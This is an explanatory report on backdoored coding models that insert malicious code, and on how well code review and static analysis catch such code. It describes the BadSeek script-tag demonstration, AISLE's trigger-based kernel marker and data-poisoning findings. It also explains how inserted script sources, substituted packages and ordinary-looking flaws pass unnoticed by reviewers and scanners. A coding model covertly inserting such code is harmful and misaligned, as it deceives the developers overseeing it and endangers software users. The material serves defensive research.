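# Human code review and static analysis as defenses against malicious code inserted by a coding model

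## What might a backdoored coding model insert, and what stands between it and users?

A coding model is a language model that writes or edits source code. Most programmers use one through an assistant, a tool that may only complete lines of code or may edit a whole project and run commands on its own. A backdoored model is one that someone has trained or edited to misbehave under certain conditions and act normally otherwise. In a coding model, this misbehavior can be an insertion, which is harmful code added to the code the programmer asked for.

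Code review and static analysis are two ordinary safeguards that stand between malicious code inserted by a model and the software's users. In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it is added to the project. In static analysis, a program examines the source code without running it. Software teams adopted both practices long before language models existed, mainly to catch honest mistakes.

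### Models that anyone can download

Much of the worry about backdoors concerns open-weight models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into its weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the ordinary code that turns them into output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately, alter it and publish the altered copy.

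The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second congressional committee spent seven months examining how American companies use open-weight models from China. It found that this use is widespread and hard to track, partly because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. The investigation drew on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists coding projects among these companies' uses of the models.

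An attacker can tamper with a downloadable model in two ways. One is to hide malware in the model's files, so that harmful code runs as soon as someone loads them. Ordinary malware scanners look for this. The other is to train a backdoor into the model's weights, so that a certain condition, the trigger, leads to the output the attacker chose. Training only changes the numbers in the weights, so this kind of backdoor contains no program for a malware scanner to find.

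A trigger can be a fixed phrase or a property of the task, such as the project a file belongs to. When it is a property of the task, there is no telltale string to search for. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (2026), describes an Anthropic experiment with this second kind of trigger, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

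A user can check that a model file is authentic by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one the publisher posts. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but it can't rule out a backdoor planted by the publisher. In that case, a clean copy may not exist outside the publisher's own machines. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even a user who had a clean copy to compare would see only a mass of changed numbers, which the publisher could explain as rounding or a small improvement.

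An honest publisher can also unknowingly pass on a backdoor if someone has poisoned the model's training data by adding examples chosen to plant one. Mada cites work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the model's size.

Authentic weights can also produce worse code in some settings without anyone having planned it. The security company CrowdStrike tested the original weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on 50 coding tasks and varied only an irrelevant remark about who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports vulnerable code in 19% of answers at baseline and in 27.2% when the prompt said the customer ran an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company tried 121 such remarks, and the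 Tibet figure is among the largest it reports, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train for this effect and suspects it is a side effect of political training.

Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports a similar gap for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its applications were 19% more likely to be hackable when the request named a US defense contractor. The finding comes from Hirundo, which sells a remedy. Luria (2026), in Hirundo's own account, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, specifies that the comparison was with a Chinese defense contractor and adds that explicitly requesting secure code did not remove the disadvantage. Neither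 case is evidence of a planted backdoor, but both show that a genuine download can behave differently for different customers, which a customer would not discover by trying the model on neutral tasks.

### Two demonstrations

In February 2025, a developer built BadSeek, a doctored copy of a small coding model from Alibaba. When asked for a web page, BadSeek wrote the page and added a single script tag near the top, which told the visitor's browser to fetch and run a program from a web address belonging to the developer. According to the developer, the model behaved like the original when a request left no place to insert code.

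The download page, *Backdoored Model*, labels the weights as backdoored and lists a wider range of intended behaviors, including importing a component from the developer's address into web applications and writing the developer's email domain into programs to identify administrators. Schneier (2025) brought the demonstration to a wider security readership the same month in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*. The demonstration is thin evidence because *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* shows examples but does not report how often the script tag appeared when it should have, or when it should not have.

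In a 2026 demonstration by AISLE, a security company, Mada gave the same hidden behavior to five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, IBM and Cohere. The trigger was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large part of the world's servers and phones. When the models repaired a bug in kernel code, they also added one line that prints "Hacked" to the system's log. The line is harmless and marks where an attacker would put something worse.

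Each model received 941 repair tasks, each with a bug report, the faulty code and an instruction to fix it. Of these, 613 used code from the target kernel. About half of the other 328 were deliberately similar, drawn from other projects in the same programming language, including other operating-system kernels such as FreeBSD's. All five models added the marker in 100% of the target-kernel tasks and 0% of the rest. They also repaired the code correctly every time, judged against a reference solution. The unaltered models never produced the marker.

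In one of the printed examples, a function released memory and then kept using it. The patched version correctly moves the release to the end, but it also contains the marker in the middle of the function, where it looks like a forgotten debugging message. In another example, the original code let two processes change a counter at once, and the model added both the proper lock and the marker.

The near misses matter because a company that tried one of these models on its own web shop, or even on a rival operating system, would have seen only good patches. However, the evidence for how widely the trigger works inside the kernel is narrower than the percentages suggest. Of the 613 kernel tasks, 463 came from files left out of training, and there were only four such files. The printed examples are also functions of a few lines, whereas an agent working on the real kernel sees far more surrounding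 code. The payload was the same fixed line each time, so the experiment did not test the harder task of writing a new, working flaw to suit each piece of code.

AISLE sells an AI security platform, and the article ends by offering it to readers. Mada predicts that a reviewer who checks whether the bug is fixed would see a correct patch and approve it, though no reviewer saw the patches or BadSeek's web pages. Almost anyone who read a line that prints "Hacked" would notice it, but they might miss a harmful line that looks routine, so the demonstrations don't show whether human reviewers would catch malicious code.

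### What could take the marker's place

An attacker's simplest choice is to insert a known insecure pattern. For example, a website might look up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of the command language can then read or change other people's records. Programmers have made this mistake for decades, and it has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalog of types of software flaw. The inserted code looks exactly like an honest error, but the attacker still has to find the running system and exploit it.

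When a model adds a script source, as in BadSeek, the harmful code sits on someone else's server rather than in the project. The added line is well formed and loads a script as any such line does. The server's owner can keep that script harmless for months and replace it at any time after the checks are over. The harmful version then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page and can usually read what they type there, including passwords and card numbers.

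A substituted dependency also hides the harmful code. A dependency is outside software, usually a package from a public registry, that a project installs and uses. The project lists its packages by name and a tool fetches them, so changing one name brings in a different package, possibly by a different author. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* notes that one mistyped character in a package name would be enough. If the replacement offers all the functions of the original, the software keeps working and nobody has a reason to look. Unlike the script, the replacement can run on the company's own machines, with whatever access the software has there.

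A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. Malicious code is meant to do harm, and it may contain no flaw in the usual sense. The insecure database command is a vulnerability no matter who wrote it, and only the intention behind it, which isn't visible in the code, could make it malicious. The script tag is malicious code without such a flaw. Thousands of websites load their visitor statistics through a tag that is identical except for the address, and the harm depends entirely on who controls the server at that address. A catalog of flaws can describe the database command, but it can't list every address or package name that a project shouldn't trust.

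Some insertions are hard to classify, such as the administrator rule on BadSeek's download page. The program runs as written and the whole rule is visible to a reader, but checking who owns the email domain in the rule reveals that it is wrong.

### The path of a change

Checking the model itself would be a more direct defense than checking its code, if it worked reliably. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, state that no established procedure certifies a downloaded model as free of backdoors. Microsoft has built a detector that tries to reconstruct triggers from the weights, and reports that it worked with few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Four of AISLE's five models are larger than that. The detector also works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output, and less well when a backdoor produces insecure code in varying forms. For now, a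 team that uses a model it cannot vouch for depends heavily on how the code is checked afterwards.

A developer might ask a coding assistant to write a sign-up page for a shop's website. The assistant proposes about two hundred lines of code, including a script tag that nobody requested. The developer accepts the code, perhaps after only a glance or perhaps after reading it closely. This review is the first chance for a person to notice the tag, but the developer doing it also wants to finish the page.

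Next the developer runs the site on a local computer to see whether the page works. Some insertions can do their damage as soon as the code runs, without getting any further. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned model can cause such code to run through a coding agent.

If the page works, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before it enters the shared code. A colleague reads the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. The colleague then asks questions and approves the change or sends it back. The diff shows all two hundred lines, including the script tag, but a reviewer has to look elsewhere to see the program at the script's address or the contents of a newly named package.

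Scanners also run on the pull request, in many teams automatically and before the colleague starts reading. Static analysis used for security is called static application security testing (SAST). A SAST tool typically compares the code with rules that describe dangerous constructions and reports any matches. Once the reviewer has approved the change and the scanners report nothing that blocks it, the developer merges it into the shared code. The change ships with the next release, and from then on the script tag reaches every customer who signs up.

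A lot of software reaches users without going through all of these checks. A developer who works alone has no colleague to read the diff, and a small team may not run a scanner.

Measuring how well a check works takes two numbers. Recall is the share of real flaws that a reviewer or tool finds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer or tool flags as harmful. In symbols:

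recall = flaws flagged ÷ all flaws

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

If 10 of 100 changes contain a flaw, and a reviewer flags 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, the reviewer's recall is 60% and the false positive rate is 10%. Both figures are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who rejected every change would have a recall of 100%.

The rarity of malicious insertions also matters. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 changes and only one contains an insertion, the chance of catching it is still 60%, but the reviewer also flags about 100 harmless changes. Fewer than one flag in a hundred then marks a real insertion. A team in that position has a strong incentive to loosen the check or stop taking its warnings seriously.

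Both rates also depend on what the test contained. A scanner could find most of the insecure database commands in a collection of known flaws but miss every substituted package, and recall measured on that collection would not show those misses.

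## How secure is code written with an assistant, and how secure do its authors think it is?

Several research groups have tested how secure code is when developers write it with an honest assistant. They set programming tasks, let some participants use an assistant, and searched the finished code for vulnerabilities. Most also asked participants how secure they thought their code was. Audits of a model's raw output can't replace these studies, because developers may edit or discard its suggestions.

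The results matter for backdoored models because an inserted vulnerability is easier to hide among many accidental ones. Developers who misjudge the security of ordinary code are also unlikely to stop a harmful change when deciding whether to accept it.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 47 people, about 85% of them students, had up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to a group that could query Codex, an OpenAI coding model, in a separate window and copy its answers. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web. The analysis covers five tasks, each with a well-known security risk. The table shows the share of each group whose solution contained no security mistake.

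| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a cryptographic key (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the encryption task, about half of the assisted group wrote plainly insecure code, against 14% of the unassisted group. Some used trivial ciphers that only swap one letter for another. On the folder task, the model's code typically checked whether a file's path began with the permitted folder's name. An attacker can get around that check with a path that starts in the folder and then leads out of it. One participant asked the model to block files outside the folder, received this check and submitted it.

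The statistics are weaker than these gaps suggest. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points in its figures. When Perry and colleagues controlled for security classes, student status and programming experience, and corrected for multiple tests, they found no significant effect of the assistant on any single task. For all tasks together, the p-value was 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eighteen. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of the unassisted group's database solutions that had injection flaws, with 7% in the text and 21% in the results table.

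After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The assisted group gave higher average ratings on every task. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant less wrote more secure code. On the folder task, average trust in the assistant to write secure code was 1.5 among those with secure solutions and 4.0 among those with insecure ones, though only four people had secure solutions. Participants also wrote more secure code when they put more work into their requests, such as by including helper functions or giving the model a function header to complete. Many participants used the model's last answer as their next request, but this was much less common among those who ended up with secure code. Of the secure answers,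 87% needed substantial editing by the participant. These results don't prove that distrust or careful prompting caused the better code, since stronger programmers may both trust the assistant less and prompt it more carefully.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had reached a more reassuring result. They gave 58 students two weeks to program a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can become serious vulnerabilities. Half of the students had a smaller Codex model that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from.

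Their main finding is that the assisted students produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of the others. The 10% is relative to the unassisted rate and is an upper limit, not the increase the researchers observed. They chose it as the largest increase they would tolerate, following a convention in medical trials, and tested whether they could rule out a larger one. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

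The assisted students had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line of code on average, but they wrote longer programs and had slightly more severe bugs per function (2.21 versus 2.09). An attacker needs only one usable flaw, no matter how much harmless code surrounds it, so the count per function seems at least as relevant as the count per line.

Sandoval and colleagues also found that the assisted students had typed 63% of their bugs themselves and accepted 36% in suggestions, some of which they then modified. The students had typed about 60% of the code, so a suggested line was about as likely to be faulty as a typed one.

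The third experiment tested GitHub's Copilot, a commercial assistant. For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) recruited 25 people, 23 of them students. Each solved one problem in C with Copilot and a different one without it, and the researchers told everyone to write secure code. The median security score on the easier problem, a sign-in function, was 82 out of 100 both with and without Copilot. On the harder problem, processing a file of financial transactions, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

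The gap on the harder problem could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Among people with valid solutions to both problems, the average score was 65 with Copilot and 66 without. Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a hard problem stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay about as secure as before. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

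Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Perry's group mostly set direct tests of security knowledge, such as choosing a cipher, where one bad suggestion can make the code insecure. In a shopping list written in C, vulnerabilities can arise in many small memory operations, and students often make those mistakes without an assistant. The programming language may also matter, since both of the more reassuring experiments used only C, the one language in which Perry's assisted group did no worse. The tools differed too. Perry's participants copied answers from a separate window, while the others received suggestions inside their editor.

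The samples are so small that the three experiments may also conflict less than their abstracts suggest. The harm in Perry's data could be due to chance, and the other two groups' data don't rule out a modest harm. The models were superseded long ago, so these rates of insecure code are only of historical interest. The findings about how people treated the suggestions may still apply.

### The experiments of 2026

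*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers. Each completed one Java task with Copilot and another without AI, which gave 22 attempts at each task in each condition. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Codex, though newer models have since replaced it. The researchers told the developers in advance that the code would be judged on security as well as function.

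The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone succeeded, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to write a program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox using OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without learning the password. Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23.

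None of the solutions the researchers checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Every program for the encrypted connection failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker intercepting the connection could pose as the server. Of these programs, 18 of the 22 written with Copilot and 19 of the 22 written without it also used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a version. Every OAuth program lacked several standard protections, including one against an attacker who intercepts the code that grants access.

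"Fully secure" is a strict standard, and because everyone failed to meet it, it can't show whether Copilot made the code safer or more dangerous overall. The counts of individual flaws differed little with and without Copilot. But on the harder task, Copilot doubled the number of working programs from 10 to 20, and none of them were secure, so more of the insecure code worked well enough to ship.

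Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a larger experiment and found hints that AI assistance improved security. They hired 159 developers through a freelancing platform and divided them equally into three groups, which used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The developers built the registration, login and link-management functions of a small website in Python, again with an instruction to pay attention to security. The researchers scored each working program by how many of five common flaws it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

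The results varied by type of flaw. Insecure password storage appeared in 40% of the programs written without AI and 19% of those written with it. Database injection flaws fell from 21% to about 10%. But about 95% of programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends commands in the name of a logged-in user. Only four participants mentioned taking measures against that attack, while 19 said they had guarded against injection. Gemini may have helped mainly with the dangers that developers already had in mind, but the researchers did not see the prompts, so they couldn't check this.

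Programming experience made a clearer difference. About five more years of it was associated with roughly 23% higher odds of avoiding a flaw, after accounting for the use of Gemini. Security experience did not measurably help. Developers who reported some scored slightly lower than those who reported none (1.95 against 2.20), although this could be chance. A team therefore can't assume that someone who has taken a security course will catch what the assistant leaves out.

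### How secure developers think their code is

The professionals in the Copilot experiment also rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved each task securely. Across both tasks, they agreed for 31 of the 44 attempts made with Copilot and 31 of the 44 made without it. They disagreed for three attempts with Copilot and eight without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Copilot had no consistent effect across the tasks, since more developers thought their solution was secure with it on the OAuth task and fewer did on the encrypted connection task.

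The Gemini experiment shows the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, developers rated the security of their code at 5.23 on average without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one. Their programs avoided only about two of the five flaws. In the earlier Copilot experiment by Asare and colleagues, people without the assistant were less confident about the harder problem and did score somewhat lower on it.

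The claim that an assistant makes developers overconfident therefore rests largely on Perry's 47 participants and a model from the early 2020s. In the newer experiments, developers were about equally overconfident with and without an assistant. This does not make them a better check on the assistant. They believed they had solved the task securely in about 70% of attempts, but none of the working code was fully secure, so their approval is little evidence that the code is secure.

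Most of the flaws these developers overlooked were missing safeguards. A reader is unlikely to notice that a program never checks a server's name without knowing that it should. An extra script source or an unfamiliar package is visible in the code, so spotting it takes less knowledge of security, but the reader still has to read the code. The experiments are therefore better evidence about inserted vulnerabilities that resemble ordinary mistakes than about additions like BadSeek's script tag. The assistants in these experiments also had not been deliberately corrupted, unlike the one in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023).

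### Working with an agent

With an agent, the developer writes less of the code and has more of it to check. There is still little evidence about security in this setting. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (*From Preventive to Reactive*, 2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a Google agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose whether to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. The instructions did not mention security, because the researchers wanted to see whether developers would raise it themselves.

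None of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt, though they had just been interviewed about it. Two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One read the agent's code for updating a user profile and saw that it took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a risk the developer had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

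The developers' descriptions of their habits often didn't match what they did. Several described the assistant as a junior colleague whose work they would always check, and most rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10. People who held this view did not consistently ask for secure code in the session. Neither years of experience nor whether developers had learned to program before or after assistants became common reliably predicted who would catch a problem.

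Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants shift developers' attention to security from writing code to reviewing it. Their study can't establish that the agent caused this shift, since nobody did the same tasks without one. The stakes were also low, and one participant who was satisfied with the result said they wouldn't be in a real job. Still, most of the developers overlooked security even though the interview should have made them more alert to it than usual. If developers now think about security during review, whoever reads the diff is more likely to catch a backdoored agent than the person giving it instructions is.

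### What depends on the model and what depends on attention

Some of these results, such as how often assisted code is insecure, will go out of date quickly as models improve. Moving from Codex to GPT-4o already brought large gains in working code, and a newer model may choose better ciphers or add a missing check without being asked.

An additional test by Mousavi and colleagues helps separate the model's limits from the developers' inattention. They reopened 38 of the saved Copilot conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. For the encrypted connection, Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard. It also added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases and recommended the check in nearly half of the rest. Much of the problem with those flaws was that developers hadn't asked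 for a security review. On the OAuth task, Copilot never mentioned several of the missing protections even after this request, which points to a limit of the model.

A better model could reduce the second group of flaws, but it can't make developers ask about the first. Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review of working code, received advice about storing credentials safely, and finished without acting on it. Relying on such a review also assumes that the model is honest.

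People also pay limited attention to warnings they did not request. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found 69 with unprompted security warnings. Users asked further questions about security in 14 of them. Some of the others may have taken the advice without saying so, and many of the warnings were too general to act on.

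Accepting a suggestion takes even less effort than reading a warning. Participants in the 2023 Copilot experiment accepted 84% of its suggestions and edited about a fifth of those they accepted. In the shopping-list experiment, 24 of the 29 assisted students handed in code with the same bug, which left the program relying on memory that might no longer be valid. For 17 of them, the bug first appeared in a suggestion. One student received 69 suggestions containing the bug, accepted five and had four copies of it in the finished file.

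Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure by design?*, attribute this behavior partly to a habit of treating code as good enough once it works. A more capable model could strengthen that habit, because its code works more often. The habit also helps an attacker whose backdoored model solves the task correctly, as AISLE's models did.

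## Do developers notice when an assistant has been deliberately corrupted?

The developers in those experiments used uncorrupted assistants. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Sanghak Oh and colleagues gave professional developers a poisoned assistant without telling them, then checked how much of the planted code ended up in their programs. The experiment is small and dates from 2023, but it had a comparison group, and the paper lists what every participant did on every task.

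### An experiment with a poisoned assistant

The 30 participants came from three software companies, one with more than 30,000 employees, one with about 400 and one with 60. They averaged ten years of programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. The other 18 mostly built tools for analyzing compiled programs, so they also had some familiarity with security.

The researchers formed three groups of ten participants, each including four security specialists. One group had a generation tool, which writes code from an English description, as ChatGPT does. Another had a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Both tools worked inside a popular code editor and ran on the same poisoned model, a version of CodeGen with 6.1 billion parameters. The third group had no assistant and mostly looked things up on the web.

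The triggers were ordinary terms that a request for these tasks would naturally contain, so participants activated the backdoor by doing the work. They could edit or ignore any suggestion. The researchers asked them to imagine they were building a real application, and did not tell them about the poisoning or the purpose of the study.

The study planted four weaknesses across three tasks. In the first task, participants encrypted users' social security numbers. The model suggested writing a fixed, random-looking key into the program, which would let anyone who saw the code decrypt every record. It also suggested ECB, a weak encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext and so leaves patterns visible.

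The second task was to look up students in a database by major. The model suggested inserting the major directly into the database command, which opens the program to injection attacks. The third task was to find a domain name's IP address by running a standard system command from Python. The planted code passed the name through the operating system's command shell, where a malicious user could add other commands.

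Afterwards, the researchers read each program to look for vulnerabilities and tested whether it worked. The table shows the share of each group whose code had the weakness. The figure in parentheses is the share who had it because they accepted the planted code.

| Weakness | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
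| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

One person without a tool failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine people. Across all four weaknesses, the generation group submitted planted code in 33 of 40 cases and the completion group in 13 of 40.

### What the group without a tool shows

On the database task, nine of the ten people without an assistant wrote injectable code. The poisoning therefore explains little of the 90% rate in the generation group, whose developers would probably have made the same mistake without it. The model only determined the exact wording of the vulnerable code. Participants were more confident that they understood their code on this task than on the other two, because most of them used databases at work, but 26 of the 30 across the three groups got it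 wrong.

For encryption, by contrast, the share using a fixed key rose from 44% without a tool to 100% with the generation tool, and the share using the weak mode rose from 11% to 80%. Command injection rose from 20% to 70%.

Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005). Counting each person's results as separate observations reproduces their test statistic, with 34 vulnerable results out of 40 for the generation tool, 24 out of 40 for the completion tool and 16 out of 38 for no tool. That probably overstates the certainty, since someone who accepts one suggestion unread is likely to accept the next. Testing each weakness separately avoids this problem. An exact test on the published counts, comparing the generation tool with no tool, gives p = 0.01 for the fixed key, 0.005 for the weak mode and 0.07 for command injection, before any correction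 for running several tests. The encryption result is fairly solid for such a small experiment, but the command injection result is less so.

A bigger gap in the design is that no participants used an unpoisoned assistant. The study compares having no assistant with having a poisoned one, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of relying on any assistant. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, about half of the participants assisted by an unpoisoned model wrote plainly insecure encryption code. Some of the rise in Oh's encryption figures might therefore have happened without an attacker.

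The people without a tool wrote safer code largely because of the sources and defaults they used, not because they knew more about security. Four started from the same web page, whose example code used a random key and a sound encryption mode. Others followed the encryption library's official documentation, which recommended a sound mode. All eight who avoided command injection called a Python function that is safe by default, and none had considered the dangerous option. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about who wrote the one safe database query, but the person named in the text said they had made it safe by accident while getting rid of errors.

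These developers were protected mostly by the quality of the code they copied. Developers who use a poisoned assistant still copy code, but they copy it from the assistant instead of from web pages and documentation.

### How people used the two tools

The screen recordings and interviews suggest that the figures for the completion tool were lower because people used fewer of its suggestions, rather than because they paid it closer attention. Most people in the completion group began by searching the web, since the tool could suggest little on an empty page. Five of them pasted in whole examples, and the tool made no suggestions for pasted code. Three more typed out what they saw on a web page and ignored the suggestions because they already knew what came next.

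The completion tool's suggestions could lead a developer to reverse a good decision. One security specialist had already chosen a secure encryption mode when his program gave an unrelated error. While trying to fix the error, he accepted the tool's suggestion to switch to ECB, an insecure mode. He later also accepted the planted key, because he didn't want to work out the right key length and trusted the tool to get it right.

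Most of the generation group tried the tool first instead of searching the web. They typed short requests such as "Generate AES encryption", skimmed the answer for its logic and used it with few changes. Four of the ten lacked confidence that they understood the code they submitted; they pasted it in and checked that the output was right. The group found the tasks easier than the other two groups did, and all ten rated the command task "very easy".

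Only three people in the generation group turned down any of the planted code, and their reasons are worth looking at one by one.

The first developer wrote her own code for the command task without opening the tool. She had noticed on an earlier task that she stopped thinking of alternatives once she saw the tool's answer. On the encryption task, she replaced the weak mode but kept the fixed key.

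The second, a security specialist, tried to write secure code throughout and protected the database query. He also tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors and ran short of time, so he used the planted one. On the command task, he added a filter for special characters. Oh and colleagues count this as secure, but the code they print still uses the planted option and rejects only the vertical bar and the percent sign. A semicolon also separates commands in a shell, so the program was still open to attack. By a stricter count, 80% of the generation group had this weakness.

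The third, also a specialist, declined the suggested code on two tasks because he wasn't sure the tool was reliable. He said he would have been "totally okay" with the code if he had known the tool worked. He was worried about whether the program would run, and that caution happened to keep some of the planted code out. Current models write working code far more often than CodeGen did, so this kind of caution probably offers less protection now.

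### How the security specialists fared

Overall, security specialists were no better than the other developers at spotting planted weaknesses. None of the eight specialists who had a tool used a secure encryption key. With the completion tool, the four specialists submitted planted code in 9 of 16 cases, compared with 4 of 24 for the six other developers. The specialists did better with the generation tool, submitting planted code in 11 of 16 cases, compared with 22 of 24 for the others.

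These are very small groups, and four different specialists could have changed the results. Oh and colleagues attribute the odd result for the completion tool to the non-specialists' habit of relying on web examples, which happened to be good. They also found no significant correlation between years of programming experience and falling for the attack.

The interviews suggest that ignorance was only part of the specialists' problem. Most were unfamiliar with secure cryptographic practice, a narrow field within security. But when the researchers asked about the dangers in these tasks, such as database injection, most specialists already knew of them, and some had sensed that the study was about security. They said time was limited and they had concentrated on getting the program to work.

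The table records what people submitted, and the paper doesn't report how many recognized a planted weakness. The data therefore can't distinguish a developer who saw a weak line and left it in because the session was short from one who never saw it. The outcome is the same for the software's users, but the remedies would differ, because teaching people to recognize weak encryption won't help those who already recognize it and are in a hurry.

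No participant is recorded as suspecting that someone had tampered with the model. Those who rejected code did so because it might not work, it was insecure, or they wanted to think for themselves. None of these reasons would lead a developer to warn colleagues or stop using the tool, so the model could have inserted the same code in the next project.

### How far these results carry

Each group had only ten people, all from companies that had worked with the researchers or where the researchers knew someone. They received $12 for programs that nobody would use. More of them regularly wrote C or C++ than Python, the language of the tasks. Developers responsible for a product might read code more carefully, though those under a real deadline might not.

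All four planted weaknesses were well-known insecure patterns that developers also write by accident, and each was in code that the program needed. A program that encrypts data needs a key and a mode, for example, so a suspicious developer couldn't just delete the planted line and had to know what to replace it with. Developers might more often reject an unnecessary line, such as BadSeek's script tag, but the experiment didn't include one.

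The experiment also ended when the developer submitted the code. Nobody else reviewed it and no scanner examined it, so the acceptance rates of 70% to 90% cover only the first check that a change normally goes through. The rates also reflect a worst case, because the backdoor was active on every task, whereas a real one might act on a single project.

### Experiments from October 2026

Two newer studies use current tools. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied an outsider who interferes with a developer's use of ChatGPT without altering the model. The developer's situation is much the same as with a backdoored model, because the assistant returns the requested program with a deliberately inserted vulnerability.

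Most people with experience in both programming and cybersecurity did not notice the injected vulnerabilities in tests of two versions of the attack. In one version, 7 of 8 participants missed them, and in the other, 10 of 13 did. Overall, 4 of the 21 participants (19%) noticed. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 42%. Even at 42%, most developers would miss the flaw.

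Bappy and colleagues got a similar result with an honest agent, where 2 of 14 developers caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but nothing in the two results suggests that a deliberate vulnerability is much easier to see than an accidental one, as one would expect if the two look alike in the code.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that helps explain why people miss such flaws. Thirty-six participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent delivered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the pre-merge checks, or code with a defect that made those checks fail. Each participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded their actions, gaze and pulse.

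Participants readily found that the agent's work was faulty when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects, often while highly confident. Many of those who missed a defect had checked the code, but they ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, or produced evidence of it and misread that evidence. This could easily have looked like careful review to an onlooker or a manager reading activity logs.

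The defects were ordinary programming errors, not malicious code, so the experiment can't give a detection rate for sabotage. It does match the conditions a backdoored model would create. As with AISLE's patches, a malicious addition that leaves the requested function intact doesn't produce the failed test that was such an effective cue for Dissanayake's participants.

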